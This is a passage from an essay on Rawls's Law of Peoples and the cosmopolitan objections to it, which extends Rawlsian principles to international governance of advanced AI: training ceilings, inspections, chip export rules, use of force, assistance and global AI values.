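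A decent people must respect a short list of human rights. These include the right to life, which covers security and the means of subsistence, and freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. They also include the right to personal property, the right to have similar cases treated alike, and enough liberty of conscience for people to practise their religion without fear. This liberty need not be equal, so a state may favour one religion. Rawls thinks that most of the genuine human rights in the Universal Declaration of 1948 are in Articles 3 to 18. That range excludes Article 19, on freedom of expression, and Article 21, on the right to take part in government through elections.

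Rawls treats these rights as conditions that any system of social cooperation must meet, since a society without them runs on force alone. He does not base them on a religious or philosophical account of human beings, which some peoples might reject as Western. A society that respects these rights is safe from sanctions and armed intervention. This may help explain why the list is short, since each added right would give outsiders another possible ground for using force.

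Rawls illustrates decency with an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims may hold its highest political and judicial offices, but other religions flourish, and their members can reach the higher ranks of the army. Its theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Groups raise objections in assemblies, and the government has to answer them. Such dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights. Rawls claims that one can coherently imagine a decent society, and that liberal peoples should tolerate it if it exists. He does not claim that Kazanistan is perfectly just or that any such country exists today, and he allows that, as a matter of historical fact, only full democracies may be able to prevent violations of human rights.

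### Why decent peoples accept the same principles

Rawls repeats the second original position with representatives of decent peoples only. Pogge notes that the veil is thin enough for the parties to know whether they represent a liberal or a decent people. Decent peoples do not fight aggressive wars, so their representatives respect the independence of others and accept a meeting of equals as fair. Since each society has an idea of the common good, its representatives want to protect its members' human rights and welfare, along with its security and independence. They value trade and accept that peoples should help one another in times of need. They therefore adopt the same eight principles as liberal peoples.

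Rawls argues that a society that treats its own members unequally can, without inconsistency, demand equal treatment from other societies, because equality between groups does not depend on equality inside them. For example, a government might consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a policy question, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. He makes the same point about universities, some of which elect their presidents while others choose them by consultation.

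The agreement of decent peoples follows largely from how Rawls defines them. A society counts as decent only if it has already renounced aggression and respects human rights, so its representatives could hardly object to principles that require both. The argument still serves Rawls's stated purpose, which is to make sure that a liberal foreign policy is also reasonable from a non-liberal point of view, not to prescribe justice to decent peoples. But it gives no evidence about how many actual non-liberal governments would accept the principles. It also leaves open whether liberal peoples are right to tolerate decent ones, and whether such different societies would keep to an agreement.

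### A realistic utopia

Rawls calls a world of liberal and decent peoples living by these principles a "realistic utopia". He follows Rousseau, who set out to consider people as they are and laws as they might be. The idea is realistic because it relies on ordinary human psychology and on principles that governments could apply, and utopian because it uses moral ideals to describe a world much better than the present one. Rawls believes that the great evils of history, such as unjust war, religious persecution, starvation and genocide, result from political injustice and will eventually disappear once all societies have just or at least decent institutions.

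Both runs of the second original position belong to what Rawls calls ideal theory, which assumes that everyone complies with the principles and that conditions are favourable enough for good institutions. Non-ideal theory deals with the world as it is, and its two parts cover outlaw states and burdened societies. Rawls starts with ideal theory because he argues that people need to know what they are aiming at before they can judge the steps towards it. In the 1993 essay, though, he says that non-ideal theory matters more in practice.

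Because of this distinction, the same principles lead to opposite policies on nuclear weapons. Well-ordered peoples have no reason to fight one another, so they could ban these weapons fairly easily. But as long as outlaw states exist, Rawls thinks some nuclear weapons must remain to deter them.

### Rules of conduct or a standard for institutions

Even someone who accepts this way of setting up the meeting may doubt that it leads to these eight principles. Pogge objects that Rawls gives the parties the wrong task. In the domestic case, they choose two principles as a standard for judging institutions. Citizens later use those principles to decide, for example, whether factories should be privately owned in their own circumstances, and they can change the answer when circumstances change. In the international case, the parties choose rules of conduct for peoples directly. They agree that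 peoples must keep their treaties, but they have no comparable standard for judging the system of trade and finance that those treaties create.

To show why this matters, Pogge describes a world in which every society is liberal or decent and the rich ones always fulfil their duty of assistance. Fifteen per cent of humanity lives in countries with an average income of about $30,000 a year, and the rest in countries with an average of about $1,200. The rich countries therefore control 82 per cent of the world's output. They use this advantage, along with better information and more expertise, to negotiate favourable rules on trade, patents, loans and much else. These rules help them grow faster, which gives them even more bargaining power in the next round. All this happens without any country breaking a treaty or falling below the level at which assistance is due.

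In a passage that Pogge quotes from *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls warns that within a single society, many separate agreements, each apparently fair, can gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair. He therefore does not let free bargaining settle a country's economic rules. Pogge finds no good explanation of why it should settle so many of the rules between countries.

The best reply is that *The Law of Peoples* is about the foreign policy of a liberal people, and a government deciding how to treat other countries needs rules of conduct. A standard for institutions is most useful to those with the authority to redesign them, such as the citizens of a democracy acting through their legislature. The world has no such legislature, and Rawls does not want a world government. The principles are also less rigid than Pogge suggests, since Rawls expects the parties to debate how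 to interpret them and says that others need to be added.

Nili, in *A Poggean passport for fairness?* (2010), supports this reply by drawing on *A Theory of Justice*. He reads Rawls's domestic principles as depending on sovereign institutions that support citizens' self-respect by publicly affirming their equal rights. On this reading, rules of conduct between peoples are consistent with the earlier book. Nili claims only that Rawls can be read this way, and he still thinks the Law of Peoples fails as a guide to the actual world.

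The reply explains why Rawls would want rules of conduct but does not show that these eight are enough. A liberal people's foreign policy includes joining international organisations, paying for them and helping to write their rules, so its government has to know what would make those rules fair. Rawls accepts this when he asks for fair standards of trade and the correction of unjustified effects, and he says one may view the Law of Peoples as governing "the basic structure of the relations between peoples".

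Pogge also shows that the parties could deal with the problem without changing their task, by adopting a further rule that peoples should support a global economic order which gives poorer societies better opportunities for growth than richer ones. Each party wants its people to remain well-ordered, and Rawls accepts that this is generally harder for a poor society. Pogge argues that great inequality between societies makes it harder still, because politicians in poor countries can gain more by serving rich foreign governments and companies than by serving their own citizens. A party that does not know how rich its people is would therefore have reason to want the extra rule. It would still want the duty of assistance, but that duty helps only societies that are not well-ordered, while the rule could prevent some well-ordered societies from ceasing to be so.

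How much protection the parties would demand depends on what causes poverty. If the causes are almost entirely domestic, as Rawls tends to assume, changing the global rules would achieve little. Pogge thinks Rawls infers domestic causes too quickly from the fact that some poor countries have done much better than others. He observes that students in the same class also get very different results, but this does not mean that the quality of teaching makes no difference.

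Buchanan (2000) goes further, arguing that Rawls's own device yields quite different principles once one recognises that a global basic structure already exists and that the populations of states are not peoples in Rawls's sense. The parties would then have reason to add principles of distributive justice between countries and principles for conflicts between groups within them. He says Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", the older order of separate sovereign states. To reject this conclusion, a defender of Rawls would have to show that today's trade rules, lenders and international bodies affect countries' prospects too little to need a separate standard of justice.

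## What the Law of Peoples implies for advanced AI

Even if a defender of Rawls can answer Buchanan's objections and keep the eight principles as written, governments still have to apply them to a technology that Rawls never discussed. The applications in this section are extensions of his text unless attributed to another author, and someone who accepts all eight principles could dispute them.

Rawls leaves room to extend the Law of Peoples. He describes a family of reasonable versions and says that a reasonably complete one would have standards for every politically relevant subject. The natural way to include AI is to return to the second original position and let the parties know that advanced AI systems can exist, but not whether their own people builds them, rents them or has none.

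### A ceiling that leaves the leaders ahead

The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling on training for every country but lets companies keep the larger models they trained before it took effect. The head start this gives some peoples does not alone violate Rawls's third principle, the equality of peoples. Rawls's parties protect their people's equal standing and equal rights, but do not ask for equal wealth or strength, and a uniform ceiling gives every people the same right to train AI.

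A party must also be able to accept the ceiling without knowing whether its people leads in AI. Rawls starts from equal rights and allows inequalities in joint institutions when they serve ends that peoples share. Avoiding a catastrophe is such an end. If training above the ceiling would endanger everyone, a party does better with the ceiling than without it, whether its people is ahead or behind, even though the ceiling freezes the gap. If the danger is slight, the ceiling mostly protects those already above it.

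But the parties could consider a second treaty with the same limit that also obliges the leaders to rent their old models to other members on published terms. It would protect everyone from new models as well as the first treaty would. A leading people would lose some profit and relative power, but the parties do not count these among its fundamental interests. A following people would be less at risk of being cut off. A party that did not know whether its people led or followed would choose the second treaty, unless wider access created new dangers. Equality among peoples therefore permits a limit that freezes a lead as a side effect of preventing harm, but it does not entitle the leaders to every advantage the freeze gives them.

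The draft's approval rule, under which American and Chinese inspectors license mid-sized training runs in other countries, is harder to defend. The common danger does not explain why inspectors from these two countries should have this authority, since inspectors recruited from many countries could do the same job. Rawls accepts unequal roles in joint institutions, but he has in mind larger contributions that bring proportionately larger returns, which is very different from one people licensing another's universities.

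### Inspectors and non-intervention

If a host has agreed by treaty to foreign inspections of its data centres, those inspections are not intervention. Rawls's second principle requires peoples to keep the treaties and other commitments they make. He also expects some international organisations to have authority to condemn human rights violations and, in grave cases, to impose economic sanctions or even intervene by force. He says the scope of these powers "covers all peoples and reaches their domestic affairs", so a common institution's authority need not stop at a state's borders.

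However, those powers concern human rights and unjust domestic institutions, and they give nobody a right to inspect a well-ordered people that has refused to sign an AI treaty. Other peoples also may not punish the refusal as misconduct. Rawls allows well-ordered peoples to deny outlaw regimes economic assistance and exclude them from cooperative arrangements, but he does not permit similar measures against a peaceful, rights-respecting people that dislikes the treaty's terms.

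The MIRI draft's presumption against selling chips to non-members comes close to such a punishment. A people may decline to sell something it reasonably considers dangerous. But when almost all suppliers refuse together and the buyer has no substitute, the effect is much like that of the cartel Rawls assumes wealthy nations will not form. A non-member that signs because it has no real alternative has not agreed as an equal, so the terms fail Rawls's test of reciprocity. The suppliers could meet this objection by selling to any non-member that accepts equivalent checks under a different arrangement.

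### A dangerous project with no hostile aim

The right of self-defence is harder to apply when a country at peace with everyone builds a system that its neighbours think could escape control and kill people far beyond its borders.

As written, the Law of Peoples does not allow the neighbours to use force. Rawls says well-ordered peoples go to war only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that the expansionist policies of outlaw states seriously endanger their safety. A reckless builder may well endanger its neighbours, but it has no expansionist policy. Rawls also gives the right of self-defence to any non-aggressive society that honours human rights, even if it is not well-ordered. The builder could therefore rightly resist an attack, and the countries that struck first would be the aggressors.

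In a footnote, Rawls extends the right slightly, allowing liberal peoples to fight when another state harshly presses them to accept terms so oppressive that no self-respecting liberal people could accept them. His example is Germany's presumed demand to France before the First World War. The footnote would cover a state that used its lead in AI to dictate another country's constitution. It would not cover a state that was only careless with AI, because that state would not be pressing others to accept any terms.

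Someone who accepts the eight principles could fill this gap with a ninth, that peoples must not impose grave risks on one another without adequate precautions. Rawls calls his list incomplete, so it leaves room for this addition. Having to hold back a risky project means losing some wealth or prestige, or waiting longer for the benefits, but a people that suffers a catastrophe may lose its territory, its institutions and its citizens' lives, which the parties are there to protect. Since the parties do not know which people they represent, they would have good reason to accept the restriction.

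It is less clear that the parties would let anyone enforce it with bombs. A party might represent the victims of a runaway system or the target of a mistaken strike, and the forecasts of catastrophe are disputed. Rawls warns of error, miscalculation and arrogance among those who propose sanctions. He also argues that the United States owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations before it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he blames its failure to make one partly on means-end reasoning, which "justifies too much, too quickly". The claim that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any number of deaths from a strike is reasoning of this kind. The parties would probably require an attempt at negotiation and a judge other than the attacker. The MIRI draft makes force a last resort, but the two states most likely to use force are also the first members of the council that reviews its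 use.

Rawls's exemption for a "supreme emergency" suspends the ban on attacking civilians in extreme circumstances, such as those of Britain when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and had no other means of breaking Germany's superior power. It applies only to a war that is already just, so it gives nobody a right to start one. Even then, Rawls thinks Britain had to be sure that bombing cities would do substantial good. A state that attacked data centres would struggle to claim such certainty if the developer might have copies of the system elsewhere.

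### Nuclear weapons and the danger from one's own system

Rawls comes closest to a policy on a powerful technology in his short passage on nuclear weapons. He argues that well-ordered peoples could ban these weapons among themselves but still need some while outlaw states exist, both to keep those states at bay and to make sure that they do not obtain and use nuclear weapons. He leaves it to experts to decide how best to do this, and treats whether anyone may ever use nuclear weapons as a separate moral question.

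One could argue in the same way that well-ordered countries should keep the most advanced AI as long as outlaw states might build it. This argument is reasonable when the danger comes from the people who use a system. If an outlaw state could use AI to break into power grids or design a pathogen, other countries might need comparable systems to find their own weak points and prepare defences.

The argument fails for a system that its own developers cannot control. A warhead can go off by accident, but it mostly sits in storage until someone decides to use it, so who holds it matters a great deal. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a peaceful democracy that builds one endangers its neighbours as much as an outlaw state would. The democracy also cannot deter the outlaw state by threatening to build one too, since that would only add a second danger. It would do better to keep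 intelligence services, inspectors and control over chips so that it can find and stop such projects.

Well-ordered peoples can easily give up nuclear weapons because they have no wars in which to use them, but they have many peaceful uses for advanced AI. Each people might be tempted to go slightly beyond the limit to advance medicine or economic growth. An AI ban would therefore need inspectors even in a world without outlaw states.

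Even when the danger is misuse, Rawls's passage on nuclear weapons supports less than a leading country might claim. He allows well-ordered peoples to keep some nuclear weapons for defence, which would not justify a commercial lead over other well-ordered peoples. He does not say which peoples should hold them, or what the holders owe to those who rely on their protection.

Rawls's account of the Second World War suggests that rules should be set early. He thinks a clear statement of just-war principles in 1945 would not have prevented the atomic bombings, because bombing civilians had already become accepted practice. By the same reasoning, governments should agree on limits for AI before their armed forces come to depend on it.

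### What assistance includes and where it stops

Rawls writes that burdened societies often lack "material and technological resources", as well as know-how and suitable political traditions. The duty of assistance therefore covers technology that a society needs to run just or decent institutions. AI that helps keep land records, assess taxes, translate court documents or train nurses would probably qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that peoples might fulfil the duty as much through technical know-how and institutional help as through money.

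But tools alone may achieve little. Rawls cites the economist Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh, which found that a fall in food production need not be the main cause of a famine. In none of the four was the fall large enough to cause a famine under a decent government that reasonably supported people in need. An AI system that predicts a bad harvest months ahead saves few lives if officials don't act on the forecast. Rawls admits there is no easy way to change a political culture, though he thinks insisting on human rights may help.

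The duty of assistance also ends once a society is well-ordered, which it can be without being rich. If two equally poor countries lack advanced AI, but courts and ministries work well in one and barely function in the other, only the second has a claim to assistance. The Oxford framework for the Global Majority covers far more countries. Rawls does add that peoples should help one another during famine and drought, and should try to ensure that basic needs are met in all liberal and decent societies. By basic needs he means roughly what citizens must have to use the rights and opportunities of their society. Some medicines developed with AI might count as basic needs, but a share of AI companies' profits would not.

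The cut-off for assistance may rise as technology advances. Rawls defines it by the state of a society's own institutions, however far ahead other societies are, but a society may need more to sustain those institutions when others have powerful AI. If criminals abroad can use AI to empty its banks or forge its court records, it needs AI defences to remain well-ordered, and better ones as the attacks improve. Rawls's domestic theory contains a similar idea. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that a complete list of basic liberties may depend on a society's social, economic and technological circumstances. Assistance with AI could therefore last much longer than Rawls expected and still have a target.

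Rawls's view limits the conditions donors may attach to aid. He thinks a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for that purpose. Offering a decent people cheap computing in return for competitive elections would go against this advice. A donor could still ask the recipient to keep dangerous systems secure, because that condition protects everyone and leaves the recipient to govern itself.

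### When a lead corrupts relations among peoples

A well-ordered people without AI can make a better argument from Rawls's concession about inequality. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that inequalities are unjust only when they have "unjust effects" on how the Society of Peoples is organised, or on how peoples and their members deal with one another. In the encyclopedia's two examples, a gap in wealth might prevent some peoples from negotiating treaties as equals, or tempt others to interfere in their affairs. Either effect would be a reason to eliminate the gap.

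A large lead in AI does not prove such an effect. The American share of the world's AI computing power shows only that countries are unequal. The 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives are closer to having lost equal standing. But many of them had little diplomatic influence before AI, so the lead may not be the cause.

An invented case shows how a technical lead could have this effect. Companies in country A run the AI systems that country B uses in its hospitals and tax offices, and the two countries are negotiating a treaty on fishing rights. A makes no threats, but B's negotiators know that replacing the systems would take three years, so they give up waters they would otherwise have kept. A has broken no treaty, and B is still well-ordered. But B agreed to the terms under pressure from its weaker position, which reciprocity is meant to exclude. If B instead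 ran the same systems on its own computers and could manage for years without updates, it could refuse the terms even though A's technical lead would be just as large. The harm in this example therefore comes from B's lack of an alternative.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls would consider such problems unlikely among well-ordered peoples, because they are satisfied with their position, generally follow the Law of Peoples, and have fairly strong institutions even when they are poorer. He also thinks that political culture is the main cause of wealth. But in the fishing case, A behaved properly and B still gave way, so good conduct did not remove the problem. Political culture also explains only part of a lead in AI. A country with honest courts, good schools and high savings still cannot make the most advanced chips if it cannot buy the necessary machines, which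 only one company produces.

A large lead in AI therefore meets Rawls's condition when other peoples cannot do without what the leader provides, or when the lead gives it the military means to pressure them. This would not entitle every people to an equal share of AI. Peoples could first try to remove the lead's unjust effect without narrowing the lead, through measures such as guaranteed access, a choice of suppliers and models that users can keep. They would have reason to narrow the lead itself only if these measures failed. Unlike the duty of assistance, this claim is open to well-ordered peoples and lasts as long as the unjust effect does.

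An unjust effect is easiest to prove after it has happened, but if leads in AI compound, by then the leader may be strong enough to refuse correction. Parties who did not know their position would therefore want remedies to begin earlier, for instance when a country comes to rely on a single foreign supplier for essential services. Gabriel describes a similar concern within a society, where ordinary market dealings can leave some people so badly off that they have to accept whatever the rich and powerful offer, unless principles of justice regulate the main institutions. A state can correct this through taxes and laws, but the Society of Peoples has no legislature to do the same.

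### Members and votes

The third principle makes each people a party to the agreements that bind it. In the MIRI draft, a council that starts with two members can amend the treaty for everyone. Supporters of the draft could reply that the other members accepted this procedure when they joined. But a representative who did not know whether their people would sit on the council would be unwise to accept it. They might let the council lower the training ceiling within a fixed range, because delay could endanger everyone, but they would hardly let two other peoples rewrite all their people's duties.

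The two powers also pay the regular budget, but Rawls does not say whether larger contributors may receive extra votes in return. The case for extra votes is weaker in an agreement that mainly produces safety, because everyone benefits from safety however much they pay. Rawls says of democratic citizens that their political judgements naturally differ, so it is unreasonable to reject all majority voting. If the same holds for peoples, it counts against giving two of them a permanent veto.

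Rawls imagines well-ordered peoples meeting in a common forum to agree on their policy towards all other regimes. This raises a different problem, about membership, because an AI agreement limited to those peoples could leave out the states whose projects worry them most, while affecting burdened societies that have no say in it. Rawls does not forbid a wider treaty, but he says little about fair terms with a government that others distrust and whose cooperation they need.

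### Human rights as a standard for AI systems

States might also want to agree on what AI systems may do for their users. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) uses Rawls to ask which values such systems should follow. Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, even if the doctrine were true. He therefore looks for Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons.

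An AI system could follow the principles of the society that uses it. Gabriel gives three reasons to seek more global principles. First, some societies support oppressive or harmful practices, and controlling a territory does not by itself give a government the right to use AI as it likes. Second, even decent moral outlooks can differ enough to cause conflict between groups. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet's basic design affects people everywhere despite local controls. Gabriel thinks AI for the whole world could follow human rights, for which scholars have found support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

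Gabriel himself has doubts about this proposal. Rights against harm are widely accepted, but they do not specify which goals a system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would provide more guidance but have much less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and it is unclear how to turn them into guidance for a machine. Existing codes of AI ethics do not solve the problem. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but people may understand these principles differently. For example, people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness covers who gains and who loses from AI. Private companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concedes that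 talk of a consensus may be premature.

What an AI system would refuse to do depends heavily on which human rights it is built to respect. A system that followed Rawls's short list would refuse to help organise forced labour or persecute a religious minority. It might still help a decent government restrict newspapers, since the list does not include freedom of expression. Developers could treat the list as a minimum and let each society add to it. But if one company's model serves users in a hundred countries, someone still has to decide how it behaves by default, and a decent people may see a liberal default as foreign pressure.

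Gabriel's 2022 essay applies Rawls's principles of justice domestically, to AI in a society's courts, welfare offices and banks. It does not develop the proposal for a global consensus.

### Where the theory runs out

Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, also limits her account to democratic societies. She declines to offer a model of global governance because, she says, Rawls's theory has several limitations in global settings, especially non-democratic ones. Her framework uses the principles Rawls designed for a democracy, so her warning applies most directly to those. The Law of Peoples does allow non-democratic members, but it does so by requiring much less of them, and it cannot support the detailed duties she derives for democratic institutions.

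Gabriel points to a more basic gap. *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, and its parties choose principles without knowing how advanced their society's technology is. They need to know this only later, when they apply the principles to particular cases. This order makes sense only if technology does not affect which principles the parties would choose. They would probably choose different ones if they knew that a peaceful people could cause a catastrophe by accident.

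Most of the questions about AI that Rawls leaves open are harmless. He gives no formula for votes or fees, and peoples could reasonably settle on any of several. His principles allow a people to accept foreign inspectors by treaty and forbid others to attack it merely for refusing. Two omissions are serious. The principles include no rule about risk, so a people could follow all eight and still endanger everyone else. They also provide no way to correct a lead in AI before it becomes irreversible.

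A ninth principle against imposing grave risks would only partly fill the first of these gaps, because peoples would still disagree about how great a risk is. The country building a system may put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand while its neighbours put it at one in ten, and both estimates may be sincere and reasonable. Rawls provides no procedure for deciding which should count.

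## One original position for everyone in the world

When two countries disagree about how dangerous an AI system is, people within each country will usually disagree too, and a disaster would harm some of them more than others. Rawls's second original position does not represent these people separately, which Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought was a mistake. Both started from Rawls's domestic theory and concluded that its veil of ignorance should cover everyone in the world, in a single global original position.

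They address readers who already accept the theory inside a country. Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, says that he offers no independent support for Rawls's view of distributive justice, and that anyone who rejects it at home has less reason to accept a global version. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Nobody deserves to be born into a rich or a poor family, so institutions may let birth affect people's prospects only where the resulting inequality does the most for the worst-off.
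2. Nobody deserves their citizenship at birth either.
3. Rawls's principles apply to a basic structure, and the world economy, with its rules and governing bodies, is one.
4. Parties who choose principles for a basic structure must represent everyone who lives under it and must not know facts that would let them favour themselves. For the world, those facts include nationality.
5. Such parties would reason as Rawls's domestic parties do, and would choose the difference principle for the whole world.

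### Citizenship as an accident of birth

Few people claim to have earned the citizenship they were born with, but they disagree about what follows from this. Rawls points out that the borders between American states are also historically arbitrary, and that this is no argument for abolishing the states. He says borders should be judged by the purpose they serve. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) objects to this comparison because being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly affects a child's prospects, while being born in Mexico rather than the United States affects them a great deal. Pogge is willing to leave every border where it is, but he wants a justification for the rule that those born on one side own all the land, minerals and capital there, along with everything these earn.

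Beitz considers the distribution of natural resources a purer case of moral arbitrariness than the distribution of talents. He admits that calling something undeserved proves less than it seems to. Nobody deserves to be born with Arthur Rubinstein's capacity to play the piano, yet someone who has it seems entitled to use it, and developing it may be a large part of who she is. Oil, by contrast, is not part of anyone's personality. Somebody has to take it before anyone can use it, and whoever takes it leaves less for others.

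Citizenship seems to fall between the two. A person's language and loyalties may be as much a part of her as a pianist's talent. But the income that comes with citizenship is easier to separate from the person, since a Norwegian would still be Norwegian without her country's oil fund, and only the income has to be arbitrary for the argument to work.

Beitz thinks that natural resources would raise a question of justice even if countries hardly traded. He argues that parties representing countries, without knowing what resources their own country had, would agree to redistribute resources, or the gains from them, so that every society has a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. Each person would start with an equal claim, and unequal shares would need to benefit those who got least. This principle would do little to distribute AI. The copper in a data centre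 is a natural resource, but a trained model is mostly the product of people's work and investment, so a claim to share in it has to rest on Beitz's argument about the world economy.

### Trade, rules and the basic structure

Beitz asks what Rawls's assumption of a closed society can mean when the subject is relations between societies. If societies had no dealings with one another, they would need no principles to govern their relations. If they were completely open to one another, the world would be a single scheme of social cooperation, and Rawls's two principles would apply to it directly. Beitz infers that Rawls must have pictured something in between, such as countries that exchange diplomats and letters but have no significant trade. Real countries depend on one another far more than that. Beitz concludes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that social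 obligations do not stop at borders, and that the veil of ignorance "must extend to all matters of national citizenship".

Brian Barry accepts that countries trade a great deal but denies that trade matters in this way. He says free exchange presumably benefits both sides but does not create duties of fair play, which are duties to do one's part in a joint scheme whose benefits one accepts. Villagers who all use a road they maintain together owe one another work on it, but if they sell pots to another village, they owe it only the pots. He makes the same point in his remark about the Beaker Folk, and adds that the spice trade did not unite East and West.

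Beitz's account of when justice applies partly answers this. He thinks it applies whenever people's activities together produce benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist. In his view, Rawls's phrase "cooperative venture for mutual advantage" is too generous a description of the societies to which principles of justice must apply. The slaves of an ancient Greek city did not cooperate willingly, and many would have been better off elsewhere, but nobody concludes that justice had no bearing on the city's institutions.

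Modern trade also depends on common rules, unlike the barter of the Beaker Folk. A buyer and a seller can agree on a price, but they cannot decide how long a patent lasts or what tariff a third country may charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that staying out of the World Trade Organization is not a real option for most states, and that members cannot choose which rules to follow. Barry's examples do not cover such a system, though he could still say that the rules of a market govern less of people's lives than the laws of a country do.

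Samuel Freeman, a defender of Rawls, counts nearly the whole legal system as part of the basic structure, including the law of property, contract and commerce, and finds nothing comparable at the global level. He accepts that standards of economic justice apply to international institutions, but denies that any institution yet exists beyond the state that calls for principles of distributive justice.

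*States Are Not Basic Structures* starts from Rawls's definition, which identifies a basic structure by its effects on people's rights and prospects. If foreign investment, trade rules and the legacy of colonial rule affect a population's prospects as much as its own laws do, then its basic structure does not end at its state's borders. Whether basic structures and states coincide is an empirical question, and the paper objects that Rawls's followers have assumed the answer without defending it. Its argument does not require a single global basic structure. There could be several, each crossing many borders, and Beitz's veil would then have to cover everyone within each structure but not necessarily all of humanity.

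Much of this dispute depends on what "basic structure" means. If it means whatever shapes people's prospects most deeply, there is at least a good case that the world economy is part of one, but if it means a body of law under one political authority, the world does not have one.

Beitz's step also has an awkward consequence. If duties of distributive justice depend on economic ties, a rich country could shrink its duties by cutting those ties, and people in an isolated country would have the weakest claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer from Miriam Ronzoni, who thinks philosophers should ask not only whether a global basic structure exists, but also whether states' power over one another gives them reason to create one. Other cosmopolitans avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement of shared institutions.

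### From peoples to persons

Even if a global basic structure exists, the parties who choose its principles might still represent peoples rather than individuals. Hoitink (2013) defends this arrangement in *Global Justice as Fairness*, where the parties do not know what their own people believes about justice at home. Hinsch (2001), in *Global Distributive Justice*, keeps separate principles for domestic and international distribution but argues, against Rawls, that the international principles must be egalitarian. So anyone who wants the parties to represent individuals without knowing their nationality needs a further argument.

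In Rawls's domestic theory, people owe one another just institutions because of what these do for individuals. Pogge uses this reason to argue for a global original position. He imagines that the domestic parties learn that their society is one of many and that a delegate will represent it at an international meeting. They would tell the delegate to protect just institutions at home, but also to look after the other prospects of the people they represent, since these depend partly on how well off their society is, so the delegate would already be representing persons.

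A defender of Rawls can answer that the delegate's instructions show what liberal societies want, and that a rule for all peoples also needs support from non-liberal societies.

Even if the parties do represent persons, they would not necessarily choose the difference principle. Chen stresses that one can accept the original position as a procedure without accepting the principles Rawls draws from it, and vice versa. Rawls wrote in the 1993 essay that it was not clear why starting with all persons should lead to a different law of peoples.

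One reason to expect a different result is that a party in the global original position, unlike those in the second original position, might turn out to represent a child in a famine or a prisoner in a labour camp. Rawls thought caution was rational when the worst outcome would be unacceptable and the parties could not estimate their chances. The first condition holds more clearly for the world than for any liberal society. Harsanyi's objection to the domestic argument still stands, though, because the parties could protect themselves against catastrophe with a guaranteed minimum and otherwise aim for a high average.

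Pogge's *Realizing Rawls* (1989) takes the argument to the conclusion that the global order is justified only if its inequalities tend to make the worst social position as good as any feasible alternative would (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His 1994 article adds two other parts of Rawls's domestic theory. It holds that equally able and motivated people should have roughly equal chances of education and a good job wherever they were born, and that members of different peoples should have roughly equal influence over the international decisions that affect them.

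### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, the world has three countries, with 2 million people in A, 3 million in B and 5 million in C. Everyone within a country has the same income, and only A has advanced AI. The parties can choose rules that let A keep its AI closed, rules that require sharing, or full equalisation. Full equalisation gives everyone in the world the same income, but it removes so much of the reward for work and investment that output collapses.

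| Income per head | A | B | C | World average | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kept closed | 100 | 40 | 12 | 38 | 12 |
| AI shared | 90 | 42 | 18 | 39.6 | 18 |
| Fully equalised | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The difference principle favours sharing because the lowest income under sharing, 18, is higher than the lowest income under either alternative. People in A would still be five times as rich as people in C, but equalising incomes would leave everyone in C with 2 less.

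Under Rawls's Law of Peoples, the result depends on what C needs to be well-ordered. If an income of 10 a head is enough, A owes C nothing, because C already has 12 when AI stays closed, and the eight principles give no reason to prefer sharing. If C needs 15, the duty of assistance applies. C lacks 3 a head, or 15 million in all, and if A covers the whole sum it pays 7.5 a head. Incomes are then 92.5 in A, 40 in B and 15 in C, and the duty ends because C has what it needs. Sharing costs A's citizens 2.5 a head more than assistance does, but C's citizens gain twice as much and B's citizens gain a little.

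Sharing also has the highest average income in this example, so the example does not show that the parties must be as cautious as Rawls thinks. If sharing reduced A's income to 80, the world average under sharing would be 37.6, slightly below the 38 with closed AI. Harsanyi's parties would then keep AI closed, while Rawls's would still share it. The difference principle might also recommend something better than sharing. If A's citizens could give up another 10 a head without any loss of output, incomes in C would rise to 22. A real application would have to compare every feasible set of rules, and nobody can calculate the results of most of them.

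National averages also hide inequality inside countries. Suppose sharing brings C's average to 18, but one million well-connected people receive 50 each and the other four million receive 10. The worst-off then have less than the 12 they had when AI was closed, so sharing is the worst of the three options for them. The poorest person in the world might also live in A, where transfers between governments might not reach her.

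The threshold for assistance simplifies Rawls's view even more. Whether a country is well-ordered depends on its laws, officials and political culture, so a country with an income of 40 might need assistance while one with an income of 12 did not. The figures also leave out fair opportunity, the effects of growth on later generations, any new danger that sharing AI would create, and political freedoms, which come before income in Rawls's theory.

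### The starting point, and a smaller proposal

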